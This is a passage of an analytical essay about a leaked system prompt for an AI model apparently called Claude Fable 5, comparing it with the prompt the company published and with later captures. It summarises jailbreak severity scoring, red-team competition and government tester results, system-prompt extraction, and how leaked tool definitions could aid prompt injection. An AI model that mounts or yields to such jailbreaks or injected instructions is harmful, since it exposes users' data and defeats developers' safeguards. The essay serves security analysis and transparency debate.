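- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

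The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational, however easy it is to obtain.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that made a model find it then would have been serious because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

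The posted text is very easy to obtain because it is on GitHub, but reading it does not enable anyone to break into a computer. It would score zero for capability gain even if Anthropic had included system prompts in the scale. The Amazon bypass would also score zero or close to it, if Anthropic's tests with weaker models are right. That result suits Anthropic, which had just spent two weeks arguing that the bypass was harmless. Still, it makes sense to compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, and Anthropic would have to rate a bypass highly if it gave access to abilities that only Mythos 5 has.

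The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a prompt that helped somebody get harmful advice on drugs or self-harm would fall outside it for a different reason.

Anthropic's later conduct fits its statement that it does not try to prevent these disclosures. According to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, Pliny posted a prompt of more than 270,000 characters within hours of the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic may have been unable to stop this, but if it had regarded the June post as a security failure, it would probably have tried to make the next one harder. Penligent, a security vendor, found no public evidence that anyone had entered Anthropic's servers, taken model weights or read other users' conversations to get the later prompt. There is no public evidence that anyone did these things to get the June text either.

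### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its 2025 list includes the disclosure of system prompts, but *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. The danger comes from what a developer puts in the prompt or expects it to enforce, so the listing doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic.

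OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states a $5,000 daily limit on each customer's transactions. If the bank's software checks every payment against the limit, a thief gains almost nothing by reading it. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, a thief may be able to persuade the chatbot to ignore it. The bank would then have a serious problem even if the prompt had never become public, because customers could discover the limit by trying to exceed it. More generally, OWASP argues that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

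OWASP (2026) announced a new edition in September, after comparing its experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents. The new edition replaces the entry on system prompts with a broader one called "hidden context exposure". According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, the new entry also covers tool definitions and policy information that developers did not intend users to see. Developers should assume that people can discover all of this hidden context, so they should keep passwords out of it and never rely on it alone to control what a user may do.

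The posted text does well by these standards. Nobody appears to have found a password or access key in it. Software outside the model seems to enforce the limits that matter most for security, so a user who reads the list of permitted websites can't add to it by persuading Claude. The classifiers are also outside the model, where OWASP recommends detecting harmful content.

OWASP also advises developers not to rely on prompts to strictly control a model's behaviour. Anthropic relies on its prompt for some safety rules, and a prompt enforces those much less reliably than a classifier would.

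### How the safeguards held up in tests

If keeping the prompt secret protected Fable 5, people who could control the prompt should have found the model much easier to jailbreak. Anthropic tested something close to this with the security company Gray Swan before the launch, offering rewards to anyone who could make a model complete a set of offensive cyber tasks. Participants could write the system prompt, which gave them far more influence over the model than reading Anthropic's version would. Older Claude models could usually complete the tasks, so a failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

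Participants in the public competition had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition succeeded.

Anthropic also gave outside testers access, and ran an automated attacker of its own. The results vary with the tester and the task.

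| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two single-task jailbreaks |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
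| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks |

The public competition's 100,000 attempts are less impressive than they sound. Anthropic estimates that they took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. They also targeted Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's, though one component was specific to each model. Participants had no API access, so they could not fully automate their attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers might be able to do both. In the private competition, Anthropic's identity checks and the short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself.

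The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did better. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to finish long tasks, but they were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to hold up for several days against top experts, so this partial success came sooner than one might have hoped. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time its testers took is not a fair way to compare the strength of these safeguards with others.

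Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and none worked. The institute's success with single questions therefore probably depended on skill and new methods, which are harder to obtain than a file on GitHub.

All these tests began before Pliny posted the prompt. The institute's jailbreak is good evidence that skilled attackers did not need the posted text, and the competitions suggest that control over the prompt did not help most participants much. The text might still save an attacker some time. On 30 June, after the text had been public for three weeks, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is only weak evidence that the text did not help, because the model was offline for more than half of that period.

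The tests also covered only cyber tasks, where the classifiers provide most of the protection. The results are weak evidence about areas where Anthropic relies on the model's training and prompt.

### How a prompt can help an attacker

In the chat app, Claude reads web pages, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, email. An attacker can hide instructions in any of these and hope that Claude follows them. This attack, called prompt injection, is the first risk on OWASP's 2026 list. An attacker who knows the model's tools can write more precise instructions.

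SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who extracts only an application's tool definitions. The attacker has no password and has not broken any rule, but now knows the tools' names and inputs and can aim later attacks at them. SecureFlag, which sells security training, rates the severity of such disclosures from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and whether the developer relied on it staying secret.

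The best argument that the posted text mattered is that its 18 tool definitions could help an attacker. Penligent makes a similar argument about the Fable 5.1 prompt, calling such leaks an "attack-chain accelerant". It compares them to learning which database a website uses, which does not let an intruder in but helps them decide what to try first.

The disclosure probably gives attackers little advantage against Fable 5. Willison had already published a list of Claude's tools in April, and an attacker could learn more by asking Claude or watching it work. Attackers would still have to get Claude to obey their hidden instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The model could still be fooled, so a tool that can send email or read private files needs protection whether or not its name is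 public.

The other argument concerns safety rules that exist mainly in the prompt. Before the launch, Anthropic found that the model gave too much practical guidance on illegal drugs when a user framed the request as harm reduction. It changed the prompt so that Claude would refuse to give doses, timing or combinations but still give potentially life-saving information in an emergency. This significantly improved answers on claude.ai, and Anthropic deferred changing the model's training to future releases. The prompt also greatly improved the model's behaviour in long conversations about self-harm.

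Someone who reads these rules can look for a request that they do not quite cover. This is a disadvantage of disclosure, particularly for people in distress, who may not have the technical skill to get around the rules on their own. But Anthropic's published prompt includes the rules on drugs and self-harm, so Pliny did not expose them. Anthropic's page also reveals more about child safety, because the posted text lacks that block.

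Keeping the prompt secret would not stop a determined user. Developers who use Fable 5 through the programming interface start without the claude.ai prompt, so they can avoid its rules without reading them. The classifiers still apply, but they cover subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, not most conversations about self-harm. If Anthropic wants the prompt's protections to apply everywhere, it has to train them into the model, as it says it is trying to do.

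### What the posted text added

An attacker could learn only a few new things from the posted text, because Anthropic and others had already published much of the security-relevant material. The table compares the main parts with what was available from other sources by the end of 9 June. Those sources include Anthropic's page with the core prompt, because its date suggests it was online that day.

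| Part of the posted text | Available elsewhere | Likely value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour rules | Yes, on Anthropic's site | Little beyond the official page |
| Classifiers and fallback | Yes, in more detail | None |
| Tool names | Mostly, since April | Very little |
| Tool inputs and instructions | Not in full | Some, for prompt injection |
| Folders and permitted websites | A user could find them by testing | Little |
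| Search, copyright and connector rules | Only in part | Very little |

An attacker would have learned far more about Fable 5's classifiers from Anthropic's own safety report, published on launch day, than from the text Pliny posted. The report explains that a first check monitors the model's internal activity for all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. It also names a fourth subject that the new classifiers cover, work that could speed up frontier AI development.

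The rules on copyright and outside apps interest competitors and publishers more than they interest attackers. For instance, a rival could copy how Claude chooses between ride services, and a newspaper could check how much of an article Claude is supposed to quote. Anthropic might have preferred to keep these details private for business reasons, but disclosing them does not make anyone's data less safe.

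The tool instruction that limits which web addresses Claude can open is closer to a security measure. Attackers who know about the limit can skip attacks that it blocks, but they could also have discovered it by testing the tool, and it still applies once they know about it.

The disclosure was not a security failure in any ordinary sense. No known safeguard depended on keeping the text secret, and there is no sign that Pliny obtained anyone's private data. The full tool definitions probably helped attackers slightly to prepare prompt injections, but no public report appears to connect an actual attack with the posted text. The disclosure would have been a security failure if the file had contained a working password or another user's stored memories.

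## What Anthropic publishes and what it leaves out

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024. Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, announced a new section for them in the company's documentation, according to Benzinga's *Google, Amazon-Backed OpenAI-Rival Anthropic Releases 'System Prompts' That Run Claude*. The oldest entries date from July 2024 and cover Claude 3. When Anthropic revises a prompt, it adds a dated entry and leaves the old one online, so anyone can compare versions.

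The archive covers the Claude website and apps. Willison regrets that it leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a desktop app that does office work for people who don't program. It also leaves out the instructions for Claude's tools. The published prompts don't apply to the API, where developers write their own.

### One version among several

By late November 2026, Anthropic had stated on the archive's index page that, for current models, it publishes only the version of the core prompt that some chats get when web search is off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, such as those with search on. The statement was not there in late October, so for most of the archive's history a reader could easily have taken the published text for the only version.

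The new notice confirms that sessions with search on get a different version, which readers of the June file had to infer. It doesn't confirm Pliny's wording of that version or explain why the child-safety block is missing.

The published prompts for later models also fit the notice. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to respond to questions about prices or message limits by saying it doesn't know and pointing to the support site. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean edition of the Fable 5.1 page, reproduces the prompt in English. The prompt describes Claude as having "no documentation access", but slightly earlier it allows Claude to search the documentation for Claude Tag, which lets people use Claude in the workplace chat app Slack. Anthropic probably adapted the published prompt from a version with search turned on and missed a sentence.

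### The missing tool prompts in 2025

In May 2025, long before Fable 5, Willison reviewed the prompts Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. He praised Anthropic for publishing them but called the missing tool descriptions a big disappointment. For those, he used a capture that Pliny had posted a few days earlier.

The search instructions alone came to 6,471 tokens, or very roughly 4,900 words, about one and a half times the length of the whole core prompt that Anthropic published for Fable 5 a year later. Some of the instructions would have been useful to Claude users. For example, a request for a "deep dive" was supposed to trigger at least five tool calls, so users who knew this could get more thorough research by including that phrase. The capture also listed the code libraries that artifacts could use, but Willison knew from his own projects that the list was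 incomplete, because artifacts could also run Pyodide, a version of Python for web browsers. Even an accurate capture can therefore misrepresent the product if the company's own instructions are wrong.

Other unpublished instructions affected what Claude would say about its own conduct. One read "Never apologize or admit to any copyright infringement even if accused", with the explanation that Claude is not a lawyer. A user who accused Claude of copying an article could not have known that an instruction had shaped the reply.

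Willison asked Anthropic to publish the tool prompts officially and hoped other companies would do the same. Sixteen months later, after asking Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, he still complained that crucial parts were missing.

### Captures of later models

Pliny has posted captures of several models since June, each longer than the one before. The Opus 5 capture from July has about 200,000 characters. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported 270,000 characters for the next capture, of Fable 5.1, in *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), and 950,000 for the one after that in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026).

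| Model | Month in 2026 | Characters in the capture | Characters in the published prompt | Published length as a share of the capture | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | About 120,000 | About 22,000 | 18% | 18 |
| Opus 5 | July | About 200,000 | Not reported | Unknown | Probably 30 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | About 275,000 | About 27,000 | 10% | 46 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 953,659 | 31,881 | 3% | 128 |

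新智元 reports that there were 30 tools in July but doesn't name the model, which is most likely Opus 5. This may also be the source of the figure of 30 that circulates for the Fable 5 file.

When Anthropic published its prompt for Fable 5.1, Pliny mocked anyone who believed it was complete and said it was "only 10%" of the real thing. The 10% figure is arithmetically correct. The published prompt grew by almost half between June and November, so the falling percentages don't mean that Anthropic published less. They fell because the captures grew much faster, and the captures don't all contain the same kind of material.

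The June file came from the chat app with memory switched off, while the September capture has a full set of memory rules. The November capture reportedly came from Claude Code, for which Anthropic publishes no prompt. If so, the 3% figure comes from comparing the chat app's prompt with the instructions for a different product.

It is also unclear which product the November capture came from. According to 新智元, it contains instructions for phoning a restaurant to book a table, filing an expense claim and renewing a prescription from a photo of the bottle. A coding tool would have little use for these instructions, and Claude Code's own prompt was only 830 words long in one earlier measurement, made with Opus 4.8. The outlet may have named the wrong product, or the session may have loaded instructions for several products.

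Skills are the largest reason for the jump. The November capture includes the text of 44 skills, about 428,000 characters in total. Pliny's June file described nine skills but did not include their text. Without the skills, the November capture has about 526,000 characters, and the published prompt is 6% of that length. If skills still work as they did in June, Claude opens one only when a task needs it, so an ordinary conversation would use very few of the 44.

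Tool definitions take up about another 330,000 characters, mostly because there are more tools. The average definition has grown only from about 2,000 characters to about 2,600. The longest, for artifacts, has 37,794 characters, which is longer than the entire published prompt and about as long as all 18 definitions in the June file combined.

That leaves about 196,000 characters of rules on behaviour, memory and safety, and the published prompt is 16% of that length. Tools and skills therefore explain much of the gap, but not all. 新智元 concludes that the prompt grew almost eightfold in under half a year, but it compares a chat session with few features turned on to one that also included dozens of manuals. A fair measurement would use the same product with the same settings each time, and none of these captures allows that.

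### Two changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Two changes Anthropic made to the published prompt between June and September attracted attention, and the unpublished text affects how to read at least one of them.

The published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a long new passage on copyright. Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even a chorus or a last line, and even if the user pastes in the lines one at a time and claims to have written them. After declining once, it should also decline narrower versions of the request. It also must not use code to draw known characters or copy artworks, so it can't recreate the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken within days that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics.

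The lawsuit may explain why Anthropic expanded or moved the rule, but not where the ban came from. The capture Willison described in May 2025 already contained an instruction never to quote lyrics "in ANY form", and Pliny's Fable 5 file has a similar ban. Both bans are in the part Anthropic does not publish. The September rule is looser in one respect. It allows songs and poems first published before 1929, so someone who asks for a Shakespeare sonnet should now get it.

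The prohibition looks new in the published prompts, but the captures show an old prohibition with a sensible exception. Both readings could be right for some conversations, because the older bans accompanied the search instructions and chats with search off may have had no such rule until September.

The other change is that Anthropic removed a paragraph about over-reliance, which was in the Fable 5 prompt but isn't in the Fable 5.1 prompt. It said that Claude "does not want to foster over-reliance on Claude" and told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking or keep repeating that it was willing to continue. Breunig would like to see the data behind the decision. At best, he suggests, the rules made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and at worst, Anthropic removed them because they made people use Claude less.

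A more ordinary explanation is that training may have made the paragraph on over-reliance unnecessary, although Anthropic has not said so. Breunig traced several rules through four versions of Opus and found that Anthropic often removes a rule once the model has been trained to follow it without being told. Sometimes the old habit returns and Anthropic has to restore the rule. Instructions to avoid "honestly" and "straightforward", for example, have come and gone. Anthropic is less likely to have just moved the paragraph to an unpublished block, since Breunig was working from a capture that includes such blocks and still describes a deletion.

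The deletion was also only partial. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic kept a rule that Claude should respect a user's wish to end the conversation and not ask them to stay. It also kept instructions to suggest a professional or a trusted person when somebody shows signs of mental illness. The deletion mainly removed the ban on encouraging further conversation with people who had not said they wanted to stop. Somebody would have to give both models the same messages to test whether Fable 5.1 encourages more conversation.

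A change in which personal details Claude may store in its memory matters to people who turn memory on, but it appears only in captures, not in Anthropic's published prompt. Breunig compares the rules and finds that in the Fable 5.1 version, Claude still may not store income, debts or savings balances, but may now store what somebody pays in rent, how often they get paid and which bank they use. 新智元 adds that the same capture bars Claude from storing a person's caste, immigration status or criminal record.

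### Weakened kernel work in Fable 5.2

The most surprising passage reported from a later capture concerns accelerators, the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models. A kernel is a small program that carries out a calculation on such a chip. Faster kernels make training cheaper for any company that builds large models.

According to 新智元, line 119 of the Fable 5.2 capture states that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise these kernels during training, so Claude should be less confident about such work and consult outside documentation. The outlet describes this as ordering Claude to play dumb. It believes the safety reason given in the prompt is a pretext for stopping rivals from using Claude to train their own models.

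The instruction can be read more charitably. A model that doesn't know about its deliberate weakness would give bad advice confidently, and a user could lose days following it. Telling the model about the weakness and directing it to the documentation makes that less likely. The objection should be to the weakening in training, if it happened, because users can't undo that by changing the prompt. It would also affect developers on the API and the organisations approved for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

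Whether Anthropic disclosed this limit itself is unconfirmed. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology. The passage also comes from a news report about a capture, so its wording could have changed in the capture or in the report.

Anthropic did disclose something similar in June. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the original safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic said it had introduced measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", and gave accelerator design as one example. Its stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Willison's title expresses the worry that users who get worse help without being told can't know to look elsewhere.

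Anthropic changed course within two days. In a changelog dated 11 June, it explained that a flagged request of this kind would now go to an Opus model, as with Fable 5's other safeguards. This history makes the reported Fable 5.2 passage more believable, since Anthropic had already restricted closely related work and said so publicly. But weakening a model in training would bring back the kind of limit that users can't see, which Anthropic had dropped in June. If the passage is accurate, publishing it in a system prompt would have been useful notice.

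### OpenAI, xAI and Google

In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products (*55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). Other companies publish some of their instructions, but often for different products.

OpenAI's practice is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's. It publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex, so anyone can read that Codex with GPT-5.5 must not mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Anthropic keeps the code and prompt of Claude Code private. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompts, though it doesn't seem to try very hard to hide them. When it launched a study mode in July 2025, it said teachers and scientists had helped write the instructions but did not release them. Willison asked ChatGPT for the text in several ways and got the same answer each time, which suggests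 that it was accurate.

OpenAI also appears to add hidden instructions to developers' API requests. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, and it answered correctly both with and without a system prompt from him. Another user extracted what seems to be the hidden text, which also sets a default answer length. Willison said he would be far more comfortable with such a prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. In its safety tests, by contrast, Anthropic treats Claude on the API as having no system prompt.

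xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has posted its prompts on GitHub. Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave the clearest reason any company has offered for doing this. In a post that he later deleted, he wrote that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see the instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI published the changes it made to the prompt. In its explanation of the incident, however, it blamed an instruction that praised Grok for not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". That instruction had never appeared in the published prompts. The public record was missing the very line that people most needed to see.

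Willison thought the cause was that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and advised the company to automate this. It is unclear how xAI fits his later statement about Anthropic. He may not count xAI among the major labs, or may have considered its archive too unreliable. The statement does cover Google, so as far as he knew in April, Google published no prompt for its Gemini chat app. The French company Mistral released the source code of its coding agent in December 2025, with the prompts in separate, readable files.

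### Whether companies should publish everything

People who want full publication give two reasons. Babuschkin and Pliny argue that people who rely on an answer are entitled to see any hidden instructions that affect it. Willison agrees but also has a practical reason. He calls the tool prompts great documentation because they explain what a product can do more precisely than its help pages, and people who have read them get more out of the product.

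The entitlement argument is strong for the rule against admitting copyright infringement, the list of personal details that Claude may store and the rules on which outside companies Claude may suggest. These affect what users hear or what happens to their information, and users can't easily discover them. The argument is much weaker for the technical inputs of a weather tool. A developer might find those interesting, but few people would be misled because they hadn't read them.

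Publishing the full text would also prevent mistakes. As long as Anthropic leaves out most of it, people who want to know the rules have to rely on captures, which can make the company look worse than it is. Pliny's June file does this by omitting the child-safety rules.

Companies that oppose publishing their system prompts have mostly just kept them private, without arguing the case at length. One plausible reason is that a good prompt takes time and testing to write, and a competitor could copy it in minutes. Anthropic evidently accepts that its customers may have this concern, since its developer documentation includes guidance on how to "reduce prompt leak" (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). But keeping Anthropic's own chat prompts secret now protects very little. Pliny posted the last two Fable captures within hours of each launch, so a competitor already has most of the text and would only be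 spared checking it if Anthropic published an official version.

Another objection is that published rules are easier to get around. Security vendors such as Penligent and SecureFlag argue this about tool definitions, although the argument is weak for Fable 5. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Claude's refusals. Its child-safety rules forbid Claude to explain where it draws the line, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". Yet Anthropic publishes those rules, including that sentence, so it must have concluded that describing the rules in general is safe even if explaining a particular refusal is not. If that is true of child safety, it is hard to see why publishing the rules on quotations or restaurant bookings would be more dangerous.

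The objection that prompts change constantly is stronger. Anthropic runs several versions of a prompt at once, depending on the user's settings, and revises them between launches. A complete archive would need every combination, and xAI's experience shows the risk of updating one by hand. The archive would also be very long. The November capture is nearly a million characters, far more than most people would read.

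Publication would still be practical. Anthropic assembles its prompts with software, so it could publish each block with the conditions under which it applies. Readers wouldn't have to go through the whole archive. Willison already uses a cheap model to summarise changes to the published prompts, and the same method would work on a much longer text.

Anthropic could begin by publishing the rules on memory, copyright, search and outside services, which together are far shorter than the tool definitions and skills. It also has the weakest reasons for keeping these rules secret. Readers know from the November notice that other versions exist, but they still need Pliny or someone like him to find out what those versions contain.
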